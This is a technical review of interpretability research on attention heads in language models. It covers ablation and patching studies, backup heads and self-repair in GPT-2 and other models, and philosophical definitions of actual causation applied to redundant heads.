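Several recent studies combine swaps with removals. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies how Llama3-70B continues patterns of arbitrary words. Given examples like "cup tree cup", the model should complete "moon sock" with "moon". Given examples like "tree cup cup", it should also complete "sock moon" with "moon".

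The two prompts have the same answer but different rules. If a head carries the rule, replacing its output in the first prompt with its output from the second should make the model apply the second rule to "moon sock" and answer "sock", which is the right answer to neither prompt. Swapping the output of a head that carries only the answer would not have this effect, because both prompts have the same answer. Yang and colleagues found heads in early and middle layers whose outputs shift the logits this way, and later heads that retrieve the word itself.

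They then removed the heads in order of their swap scores, highest first, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers instead, it fell to zero only after almost every head was gone. They conclude that all three groups of heads are sufficient and necessary.

The removals are good evidence that the model depends on the groups. The claim of sufficiency is more doubtful, because the paper uses "sufficient" to mean that swapping a head's output changes the logits in the predicted direction. A head that moves the logit difference a tenth of the way would meet that standard. The control heads were also the least influential ones available, which makes the contrast look sharper than it would with random heads.

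Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, gave five models a record with a website's name and its IP address. One prompt asked for the address (or, for some records, the name) and the other asked what category the website belonged to. For each of the 50 heads whose removal did most damage, they measured both directions at the last token:

N = log p(answer | address prompt) − log p(answer | address prompt, head from category prompt)

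S = log p(answer | category prompt, head from address prompt) − log p(answer | category prompt)

N measures necessity and S measures sufficiency. Heads whose removal hurt retrieval more than it hurt three control tasks were ranked by N + S, and the top 20 were kept. Adding the scores loses the distinction between necessity and sufficiency, which is the reason to measure both. A head with N = 2 and S = 0 ranks the same as one with N = 0 and S = 2, although the gates show that these are very different situations.

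Kadir and colleagues ran a second search, which removed heads cumulatively and at each step picked the one that did the most additional damage. It stopped at ten heads or fewer, and only three to five of them were among the 20 from the first search, although the two sets were equally damaging. Kadir and colleagues take this as a sign that their result doesn't depend on the search method. That's fair for the claim that some set of heads is important, but the small overlap weakens the claim that a particular head is responsible, because the search method partly determines which heads are identified.

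The most thorough of these studies is Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, prompts with 200 letters, each a B or a C, followed by 50 A's and a request to answer "various" or "successful". Neither answer is correct. They compared prompts with 50 and 150 B's, and called the change in the logit difference the count effect, Δ. Then they scored sets of heads in two ways:

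removal = 1 − |Δ with the heads set to zero| / |Δ|

recovery = 1 − |Δ − change from patching| / |Δ|

To compute the recovery score, they replaced each head's output with its average output from the other count, in both directions, and averaged the results. A change that overshoots Δ lowers the score. Removing a head that writes the same vector on every prompt can disrupt the model, but if the head shifts both prompts equally, removing it leaves Δ unchanged. The removal score then gives the head no credit, which is an advantage over measuring only the drop in performance.

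A search that weighed both scores picked up to 12 heads for each way of ordering the letters:

| Order of the letters | Count effect | Heads | Removal | Recovery | Removal with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's first | 0.239 | 1 | 90.6% | 97.4% | 2.0% |
| C's first | 1.965 | 12 | 65.5% | 75.9% | 4.3% |
| Alternating | 1.659 | 3 | 91.6% | 91.4% | 6.1% |
| Random | 3.184 | about 7 | 86.6% | 82.3% | 6.9% |

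The random heads matched the selected ones in number and layer, so the gap isn't due to how many heads were removed or how deep they were in the model.

The first row is about as close as researchers have come to tracing an effect to a single head. Zeroing that head removes nine-tenths of the count effect, and swapping its output reproduces nearly all of it. But the effect is small. It changes the logit difference by 0.239, which raises the odds of one answer over the other by about 27 percent. The 90.6 percent also comes from a single pair of prompts, because fixing the order of the letters leaves only one prompt for each count. Li and colleagues partly made up for this by testing the same head on three new pairs of counts. On average, zeroing it removed 83 percent of the effect and swapping its output recovered 87 percent.

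The search may also have missed heads that act only through later heads, because it started from the half of the model's heads with the largest direct contributions to the count effect.

Li and colleagues also tried eight kinds of replacement, which bears on the problem that Miller and colleagues raised. In the worst case, replacing the single head's output still removed 81 percent of the count effect, and replacing the outputs of the set of 12 removed 52 percent. So the heads seem to have an effect whichever replacement is used, though its size varies. Changing the answer words mattered more. When the model had to choose between "cat" and "dog", replacing the outputs of the heads selected for "various" and "successful" removed only 38 percent of the count effect on average. The same heads passed both of the study's thresholds, 85 percent removal and 70 percent recovery, in only 6 percent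 of 1,024 combinations of letter order and answer words.

Finally, Li and colleagues tested heads on ordinary language. They gave the model 16 reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. The model answered correctly 77 percent of the time. Removing eight heads selected on letter prompts with yes-or-no answers lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads in the same layers and 15.2 for heads selected on the reports themselves. The heads selected on letter prompts evidently matter for the reports too. But both tasks end in "yes" or "no", and Li and colleagues acknowledge that these heads may help produce the answer rather than weigh the evidence.

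## Evidence from intervening on several heads: backups and self-repair

The three name mover heads in GPT-2 small attend to "Mary" and raise its logit in the IOI task. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the average logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, much less than their role would suggest. Removing these heads together with the eight backup heads listed by Wang and colleagues did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the losses from removing each head separately.

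If heads acted independently, the separate losses would add up to the joint loss. The difference between the two is an interaction effect:

interaction = loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B)

Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference. Head B adds 2.5 when A's output is missing and nothing when it is present. Head C never adds anything.

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | – |
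| A | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 3 |
| A and C | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The interaction between A and B is 3 − 0.5 − 0, or 2.5, and the interaction between A and C is zero. Someone who removes heads one at a time will conclude that A matters a little and that B is as useless as C, even though the model needs at least one of A and B to do the task.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads were a by-product of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla that was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then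 measured how the direct effects of the later layers changed.

In one example from "The Hydra Effect", replacing the output of attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more strongly to the model's top answer. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

For most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less harm than the loss of its direct effect alone would have done. The researchers had expected at least as much harm, because later layers might also depend on the removed layer. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

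Some of this compensation came from attention layers that increased their contributions. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally push down the logit of the top answer but pushed it down less when the attention layer's output was ablated. The MLPs' share grew with the depth of the ablated layer. When McGrath and colleagues ablated layer 23 of 32, the MLPs accounted for almost all of the compensation.

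McGrath and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of compensation with a toy model in which removing a component has no effect at all. The following version, in which the compensation is only partial, is closer to what they measured. In both rows, the head writes 3 towards "Mary":

| Response of the later component | Its output with the head present | Its output with the head removed | Logit difference with the head present | Logit difference with the head removed |
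|---|---|---|---|---|
| It starts contributing | 0 | +2 | 3 | 2 |
| It stops cancelling | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In both rows, the head's direct effect is 3, and removing it lowers the logit difference by 1. But in the top row the head supplied the whole logit difference in the normal run, while in the bottom row the later component was already cancelling two-thirds of what the head wrote. So these two measurements alone can't show whether the head's net effect was large or small.

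A layer contains many heads, so these experiments can't show how the model responds to losing just one. McGrath and colleagues also leave open why a model would learn to compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use. They speculate that components occasionally break by accident during training, which would favour networks that can work without them.

### Measuring self-repair for single heads

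Rushing and Nanda looked for the same behaviour when they ablated single heads on ordinary text, in models from several families. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. For example, take a head with a direct effect of 0.5. Replacing its output with output from unrelated text brings its direct effect to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

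If the head was helping and this number is negative, the later components did worse without the head. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage and don't count it as repair.

They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, including some heads in the last layer of models where no other head or MLP reads their output. The only thing left that can respond is the final normalisation. If S is the size of the residual stream before the ablation and S′ its size afterwards, then

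Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so S/S′ is greater than 1 and the first term offsets part of the lost direct effect. If the correct token has a logit of 10, S/S′ is 1.02 and ΔDE is −0.5, the first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. The formula for self-repair gives 0.19, even though no other component changed its output.

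How often the residual stream shrinks depends on what replaces the head's output. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was highest, the stream shrank 91 percent of the time with resampled outputs and every time with zeros. For another last-layer head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head's output had been adding to that logit.

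Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They used only the 2 percent of tokens on which each head had its highest direct effect, and limited the share on each token to between 0 and 100 percent. Without these steps, extreme values dominated the averages. They describe the figure as a rough indication and point out that, because of the limits, it could partly mean that normalisation outweighs the head's whole direct effect in about 30 percent of cases.

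Another part of the repair came from small numbers of neurons that normally lower the logit of the token the head favours, and lower it less when the head is ablated. On more than 40 percent of the tokens tested in Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect. But different neurons did this on different prompts. When one head in Pythia-160M was ablated, no single neuron ranked among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16 percent of the tokens.

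### What the variation means for single prompts

The amount of repair also varies greatly from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted heads 22.11 and 20.6 of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens. On average, later components compensate for both heads, but the points are widely scattered. Repair can be close to zero on some tokens and exceed the head's direct effect on others, where the model does better without the head.

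An average repair rate can't be used to correct a result from one prompt. Suppose later components make up for 60 percent of a head's direct effect on average, and removing the head on the prompt about Mary and John lowers the logit of "Mary" by 0.1. The head's direct effect on this prompt could have been 2, with nearly all of it repaired, or 0.1, with no repair. Dividing 0.1 by 0.4 gives 0.25, which could therefore be far from the head's actual direct effect.

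A claim about a single prompt requires measuring both numbers on that prompt. This takes only one normal run and one altered run, and both numbers are exact for the replacement used. With resampling, though, a different replacement may give different numbers. McGrath and colleagues found that their results varied substantially with the prompt that supplied the replacement, so they averaged over 15 such prompts. The same variation may explain some of the scatter in Rushing and Nanda's plots.

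Self-repair is less likely to undermine general claims about which heads matter. Rushing and Nanda note that repair is usually incomplete and that a few components matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error in a head's measured effect seldom changes which heads look important. Heads near the cut-off may still be misclassified.

### Are backup heads a separate kind of head?

Wang and colleagues classified backup name movers as a separate type of head in the IOI circuit. On more varied text, Rushing and Nanda saw these heads copying names even with nothing removed. When they fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the backup heads began copying names on the IOI task too. So "backup" seems to describe the role these heads play on this task rather than a special type of head that is useful only after damage.

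Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job. In their account, the first head to detect that a name is needed copies it and writes a signal that the job is done, which keeps later heads from copying the name again. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head copies the name. The broader idea, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis, is that each layer refines a running guess at the next token.

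One head in GPT-2 Medium, 21.1, behaves as if it responds to such a signal. Adding three times the head's output to the residual stream it reads weakened its direct effect. But the paper also reports that previous token heads and induction heads, which the IOI circuit depends on, don't seem to have replacements, so the hypothesis probably doesn't apply to every head.

### Searching for backups by removing heads together

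Gong and colleagues turned the search for backups into a procedure, which they call conditional co-ablation. The researcher first chooses a set of heads to remove, such as the three name movers. Every other head u then gets a score:

score(u) = size of u's effect with the set removed − size of u's effect with the set in place

The effect of u here is the change in the logits when u is removed. Gong and colleagues measure its size by taking the variance of these changes across the whole vocabulary, weighting each token by the probability the intact model gave it, and averaging over prompts. The researcher therefore doesn't have to specify that "Mary" is the right answer.

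In the example with heads A, B and C, removing B has no effect while A is in place but a large effect once A is removed, so B gets a high score. C scores zero. A head that matters equally in both conditions also scores zero, because the score measures only how much more important a head becomes when A is removed.

Scores from the intact model can miss backups like B entirely. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same output, the same gradient and the same effect when removed alone. In that case, any score calculated from these measurements is the same for both heads, and telling them apart requires removing the primary heads.

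They also show that the change in u's effect on the logits equals the sum of all u's interactions with the removed set. With three name movers there are seven interactions: one with each head, one with each pair and one with all three together. The method measures only their total.

The proof assumes perfectly dormant backups, but the real ones in GPT-2 small are not quite dormant. The eight listed backups together contribute 0.57 directly to the logit difference in the intact model, and their contribution rises to 1.68 when the name movers are removed. Scores from the intact model should therefore be somewhat better than chance for finding them.

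Gong and colleagues tested this by ranking the 141 heads other than the name movers. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would have an AUC of 0.5 on average.

| Score | State of the model | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| AtP*, the best gradient score | intact | 0.665 |
| Size of the head's removal effect | name movers removed | 0.758 |
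| Conditional co-ablation | both, compared | 0.941 |
| AtP* | both, compared | 0.938 |

Comparing the two states evidently matters more than how the effect is measured, since the gradient score does almost as well once it uses both. Some other heads still rank above the backups. Conditional co-ablation had an average precision of 0.557, compared with 0.098 for AtP* on the intact model, where a score of 1 would mean that every backup ranked above every other head.

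The test also favours methods of this kind. Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads took over, so a method that does much the same thing should agree with their list. The measure closest to their procedure, the change in each head's direct contribution, scored highest, with an AUC of 0.971.

A control experiment gives better evidence that the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular rather than to disruption in general. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in the damage done by removing them and in how far they shifted the model's output. Removing these sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUC of 0.40, which is no better than guessing.

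They also tested whether the response is what protects the answer. After removing the name movers, they froze eight other heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads couldn't compensate:

| Heads frozen | Further fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The eight listed backups | 0.57 ± 0.09 |
| The eight with the highest co-ablation scores | 0.90 ± 0.07 |
| Eight random heads | 0.27 ± 0.37 |

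This doesn't depend on Wang and colleagues' list being right, and it suggests that the list is incomplete. Both selected sets contain eight heads, so the set that did more damage must include heads outside the list, and some of the compensation comes from those heads.

Adding the top eight heads to a circuit that lacked backups also brought its response to the loss of the name movers closer to the full model's. The gap between the two responses shrank from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit. However, adding the heads with the largest effects after the removal shrank the gap further, to 0.18, even though those heads matched the known backups less well.

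The evidence is weaker for heads other than the name movers. Gong and colleagues compared the scores with directly measured repair in twelve tests covering four kinds of heads. The rank correlation was positive in eleven of them but averaged only 0.12. In each of eight other models, completing a circuit with high-scoring induction heads worked better than adding random heads, but it worked better than adding the model's next induction heads in only five. The method also requires someone to identify the primary heads first.

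### Are the backups already active before anything is removed?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for a removed component were already working against its signal. On their account, the removal ends this opposition and does not switch the other components on.

They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters factual statements to judge as true or false. Each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of deleting the core, they moved its value step by step from the normal one towards its value on the partner prompt:

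value(λ) = m − λΔ/2

Here m is the midpoint of the normal value and the partner's value, and Δ is the partner's value minus the normal one. The core has its normal value at λ = 1, the midpoint at λ = 0, and the partner's value at λ = −1. They call λ the dose.

At each dose, they measured how much every later unit contributed to the right verdict by swapping that unit's value for its value on the partner prompt. (In the partner run, they shifted the core by the same amount in the opposite direction.) They found that the contribution E follows roughly a straight line:

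E(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call the unit a counterweight if γ is negative, which means its contribution rises as the signal weakens, and a relay if γ is positive, which means its contribution falls.

For one neuron in Gemma-2-9B, the fitted line on true statements is −0.33 − 0.73λ, which gives a contribution of −1.06 in the normal model (λ = 1), −0.33 at the midpoint (λ = 0) and +0.40 after a full swap (λ = −1). The measured values at the two ends were −1.42 and +0.47. To a researcher who measured only before and after the intervention, the neuron would seem to have reversed its contribution to preserve the verdict. On the dose account, it responded to the core in the same way throughout.

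#### Where ordinary ablations fall on this scale

Replacing the core's value with any number v is equivalent to a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose the core's value is 6 on the true statement and 2 on its partner, so that m is 4 and Δ is −4. Replacing the 6 with the average of 4 gives a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −2, which is twice as far from the midpoint as a full swap. In this example, zero ablation gives the model a stronger version of the opposite signal rather than just removing the original one. A resampled value may give a dose near 1 or near −1, depending on which kind of statement it came from.

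Even mean ablation can miss the midpoint on individual prompts. Ahmad and colleagues calculated that, on IOI prompts, it gives name mover 9.6 a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40 percent of prompt pairs, compared with 8 percent for 9.9. These differences in dose between prompts may explain some of the variation in repair.

#### The evidence for a straight line

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions that the core could influence, where a direction is a single neuron or a similarly small part of a head or an MLP. For 68 of them, γ was reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Versions of the four models without instruction tuning showed the same responses, so instruction tuning doesn't cause them.

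However, 49 of the 68 are MLP neurons and one is another MLP direction. Only 18 belong to attention heads, and each of those is a single channel or direction, not a whole head. The researchers also chose the 81 because their outputs promote or suppress words like "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other parts of the models.

They tested the line by fitting it at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and predicting the contributions at ½ and −½. It explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variation in each model. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments gave about a quarter of the line's error, and a curve gave even less. The response is therefore smooth but curved, and a line is a fair approximation to it. Beyond a full swap, the response levels off and the line no longer holds for most directions.

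They ran a separate experiment on whole heads in GPT-2 small, using 300 pairs of IOI prompts with the two names exchanged. The core was the pair of name movers 9.6 and 9.9, which can influence ten of the circuit's heads in later layers. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights:

| Head | Role, as Ahmad and colleagues list it | γ |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 |
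| 11.2 | backup name mover | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | backup name mover | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | backup name mover | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | backup name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | backup name mover | −0.018 |

Of the three remaining heads, 10.1 and 10.6 barely responded. The negative name mover 11.10 had a curved response, which became straight when Ahmad and colleagues swapped 10.7 along with the core. This suggests that 11.10 responds to the core mostly through 10.7.

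The release account fits head 10.7 well, because the head pushes against "Mary" less when the name movers no longer raise that name's logit. For the backups, the evidence is weaker than the claim that "all seven are counterweights" suggests. A negative γ means only that a head's contribution rises as the name movers' signal weakens, which would also be true of a backup that was idle beforehand. As a group, the listed backups also write towards the right name in Gong and colleagues' intact model, so they don't oppose the answer as 10.7 does.

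The two experiments also removed different sets of heads. Ahmad and colleagues left the third name mover, 10.0, free to respond and found that it also compensated for the removal. Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers, which may produce a larger or different response in the backups.

### How much is due to normalisation?

Ahmad and colleagues calculate that normalisation accounts for at most 4.5 percent of the response they measured, while Rushing and Nanda's figure was about 30 percent. The two figures come from different interventions and are percentages of different quantities, so they do not contradict each other. When Gong and colleagues froze the normalisation factor, the listed backups kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance.

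| Study | Intervention | Effect of normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | replacing one head's output with output from unrelated text | about 30% of the head's direct effect |
| Gong and colleagues | removing three name movers | about 20% of the backups' growth in importance |
| Ahmad and colleagues | swapping the core's signal for the opposite one | at most 4.5% of the change in a later neuron's contribution |

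Unlike a removal, a swap replaces the original output with another of similar size, so the residual stream doesn't have to shrink. The stream often grew when Ahmad and colleagues pushed the core well past a full swap. Normalisation explained at most 0.6 percent of the change at a full swap, and the 4.5 percent figure comes from the largest dose they tried.

Their figure is also based on three neurons, one in each of three models, with 50 pairs of statements per model. They say it doesn't apply to deletions, where researchers should still freeze the normalisation factor. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, freezing it raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, because it reduced the apparent growth of other heads more than that of the backups.

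### What would decide between recruitment and release

Freezing the backups blocks their response whether they were about to switch on or were already responding to the name movers, so it can't settle the dispute. Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers in stages and found that the backups' response grew with each stage. This fits the view that the backups were already responding, but removing a whole head is too large a step to rule out a threshold.

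A better experiment would weaken all three name movers together in small steps, with the normalisation factor frozen, and record each backup separately. Removing the name movers completely raises the listed backups' direct contribution by 1.11. If the response is linear, weakening the name movers by 10 percent should raise that contribution by about 0.11. If the backups don't respond until the name movers' signal is nearly gone, the contribution should hardly change.

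Ahmad and colleagues accept that their account would be refuted if anyone found a component that barely responds in the normal model and becomes active only under ablation. In their IOI experiment, the seven heads in the table already responded smoothly at the smallest step, a quarter of a full swap. This counts against a sudden switch in those heads, at least while head 10.0 is still in place.

If the response is smooth, researchers may be able to find backups without removing anything. Gong and colleagues' proof covers scores that describe each head on its own, not measurements of how one head responds to a slight change in another. Slightly changing the name movers could therefore reveal a backup that those scores miss. The weights may also help identify backups. Across the ten heads in the IOI experiment, those whose query weights aligned better with what the core writes tended to respond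 more strongly (rank correlation 0.82), although ten heads is a small sample.

A straight line still wouldn't be enough to determine how much credit the name movers deserve, because a later head that starts contributing can have the same slope as one that stops cancelling. To tell these apart, researchers need to know what the later head contributed before the intervention.

For head 10.7 that contribution was negative, so some of what the name movers wrote never reached the answer. This partly explains why removing them caused only a small loss. The backups were mostly inactive while the name movers did the copying, a pattern philosophers call preemption, and to that extent the small loss understates what the name movers did.

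## What theories of causation say when heads are redundant

Removing the name movers from GPT-2 small does little damage to its answers, even though these heads do most of the copying in a normal run. Philosophers have argued about cases like this for decades, and computer scientists have since written definitions of "cause" that are precise enough to apply to a network. The definitions disagree about redundant heads, often because they differ on choices that researchers also have to make when designing an experiment.

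### The but-for test and the two rocks

In 1748 David Hume wrote of cause and effect that "if the first object had not been, the second had never existed". David Lewis turned the idea into a theory in 1973, and Mueller says most causal research on neural networks takes that theory for granted. In Lewis's theory, an event E causally depends on C if E would have happened with C and would not have happened without it. The second condition is the but-for test. Researchers apply it when they remove a head and check whether the model still prefers "Mary".

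The standard counterexamples involve two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. In overdetermination, both rocks hit at the same moment, and either alone would have shattered the bottle. Neither throw passes the test, because the bottle would have shattered without it. In preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was. Suzy's throw still fails the test, because Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, but nearly everyone would say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't.

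### Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual causes in 2001 that was meant to handle such cases. An actual cause is a cause of one particular event, so the definition fits single-case claims about heads. It describes a situation using variables and equations that determine each variable from others. In a transformer, the heads' outputs can serve as variables, the weights fix the equations, and the prompt supplies the starting values.

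Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, restates the original and proposes a simpler version. In both, X = x is a cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

1. X had the value x, and φ happened.
2. In some permitted test situation, φ depends on X.
3. X contains nothing superfluous. This stops "Suzy threw and sneezed" from counting as a cause.

The versions differ over which test situations condition 2 permits. Let [X ← x′, W ← w] φ mean that φ happens if we set X to x′ and some other variables W to w. The original version requires values x′ and w such that:

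(a) [X ← x′, W ← w] not φ

(b) [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] φ, for every subset Z′ of the remaining variables, where z stands for their actual values

Part (a) is a but-for test in altered circumstances. We may change the other variables to values they never had, such as Billy not throwing, and then ask whether the bottle's shattering depends on Suzy's throw. Part (b) prevents this freedom from making Billy's throw a cause too. If Suzy doesn't throw, the shattering depends on Billy's throw. But his rock actually hit nothing, and if we hold that fixed, his throw no longer shatters the bottle, so it fails part (b).

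Halpern and Pearl tightened part (b) in 2005 after a counterexample. The modified version of 2015 drops it and restricts part (a) instead:

[X ← x′, W ← w*] not φ, where w* are the values that W actually had

We may now freeze other variables, but the only one we may change is X itself.

A voting example that Halpern takes from Livengood gives one reason to prefer the modified definition. A candidate beats a rival by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate gets none. The rival's two voters are causes of the victory under the original definition, but not under the modified one. The original definition includes them because, if eight of the winner's voters had switched to the third candidate, the winner would have led that candidate 9 to 8, and one of the rival's voters could have forced a tie by switching too. A language model also chooses among many candidates, so by similar reasoning a head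 that raises the logit of "John" might count as a cause of "Mary" winning under the original definition.

### Two toy networks

Each of the following networks has two heads, A and B. A head's value is 1 if it writes a signal and 0 if it doesn't. The network gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" (Y = 1) if at least one signal is present, and a lower probability (Y = 0) otherwise.

- **Parallel network.** Both heads write the signal on this prompt and neither affects the other. So A = 1, B = 1 and Y = A or B.
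- **Backup network.** Head B writes only if A doesn't. So A = 1, B = 1 − A = 0 and Y = A or B.

Neither head passes the **but-for test** in either network. In the parallel network, setting A to 0 leaves B at 1, so the model still prefers "Mary". In the backup network, setting A to 0 switches B on, with the same result.

Under the **original Halpern-Pearl definition**, both heads are causes in the parallel network. If we set B to 0, Y depends on A, so A is a cause, and by symmetry so is B. In the backup network, B is already 0. If we hold it there and set A to 0, Y becomes 0, so A is a cause. B's inactivity is not a cause, because switching B on could never turn "Mary" into "John".

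Under the modified definition, we can no longer set B to 0 when testing A alone in the parallel network. With B held at its actual value of 1, changing A leaves Y at 1, so A by itself is not a cause. Changing both heads does change Y, so the pair is a cause and each head is part of that cause. In the backup network, A is still a cause, because the test for it used only B's actual value.

**Degree of responsibility.** Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the original definition into a score:

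responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the outcome depends on X, and anything that isn't a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's voters has responsibility 1. In the parallel network, we must change one head to make the other decisive, so each head scores 1/2. In the backup network, B already has the value we need, so we change nothing and A scores 1. B scores 0 because it isn't a cause.

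**Shapley value.** This measure comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Start with every head off, switch the heads on one at a time, and record how much the output rises at each step. A head's credit is its average rise over all possible orders. With v(S) for the value of Y when only the heads in S may operate, the formula for two heads is:

credit(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A, B) − v(B)]

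In the parallel network, v(none) is 0 and the other three values are 1, so each head gets ½. The backup network has the same four values, because B writes the signal when B is allowed to operate and A is not, so each head again gets ½.

| Measure | Parallel network: A | Parallel network: B | Backup network: A | Backup network: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause | not a cause |
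| Original definition | cause | cause | cause | not a cause |
| Modified definition | part of a cause | part of a cause | cause | not a cause |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The Shapley value gives half the credit to a backup head that wrote nothing on this run. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mistake in SHAP, an explanation tool based on Shapley values. In its example, a bank checks credit scores only for men and rejects every woman. Alice has a bad credit score, and the bank rejects her without checking it. SHAP tends to split the responsibility about evenly between her gender and her credit score.

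The mistake in the backup network comes from how we defined v, not from the averaging. If letting B operate means restoring its output from the actual run, which was 0, then v(B) is 0 and head A gets all the credit. A report of Shapley values for heads therefore needs to specify whether the later heads could respond.

### What freezing later heads can and cannot reveal

Researchers already run the test that makes A a cause in the backup network when they measure A's direct effect, which means removing A with the backup frozen at 0. When they measure its total effect, they let the backup respond, which amounts to the but-for test. In this network, then, choosing between the but-for test and the modified definition means choosing which of these two standard experiments should decide whether A is a cause.

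The two don't always match, because the modified definition lets us choose what to freeze. Halpern gives an example that matters for path patching. Suppose an early head activates two later heads, and either of them is enough to produce "Mary". The early head passes the but-for test, since without it neither later head activates. But if we freeze either later head in its active state and then remove the early head, the model still produces "Mary". A researcher who checks only one route at a time would therefore conclude that the early head does nothing.

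Freezing can also make a head count as a cause when it arguably isn't one. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, and the victim survives. If we hold the poison fixed and take away the antidote, the victim dies. Every version of the definition therefore counts the bodyguard as a cause of the survival, even though the antidote only neutralised a danger it had brought about.

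A head can be in the same position as the bodyguard. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference, a later head subtracts 3 whenever A writes, and the rest of the model adds 1. The logit difference is 1, and it stays 1 if we remove A and let the later head respond. If we freeze the later head at −3, removing A lowers the logit difference to −2, and "John" gets the higher logit. A is therefore a cause of "Mary" under all the definitions, as it is in the backup network, even though the later head was idle there and cancels everything A writes here.

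Halpern would deal with the bodyguard by asking how normal the test situation is. Poison without the antidote contradicts the story, so we shouldn't rely on a test that assumes it. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already concluded that a theory of causation needs some account of what is normal in addition to equations. This solution is awkward for heads, because freezing the backup at 0 while A is off also produces a state that the backup network never reaches by itself. If we reject every abnormal state, we lose the test that made A a cause there.

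Chockler and Halpern notice the same difficulty in the rock-throwing example. Suzy's responsibility is 1 only if we may suppose that she doesn't throw and that Billy, who never misses, misses anyway. If we rule this out, we have to suppose that Billy doesn't throw, which counts as one change and lowers her responsibility to 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later version, makes the degree of responsibility depend on a ranking function, which orders situations by how abnormal they are. In the backup network, A's responsibility falls further, from 1 to 0, because the network has no variable for whether the backup is able to write, so ruling out the abnormal state leaves no way to make Y depend on A.

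#### Verdicts also depend on the variables and their alternatives

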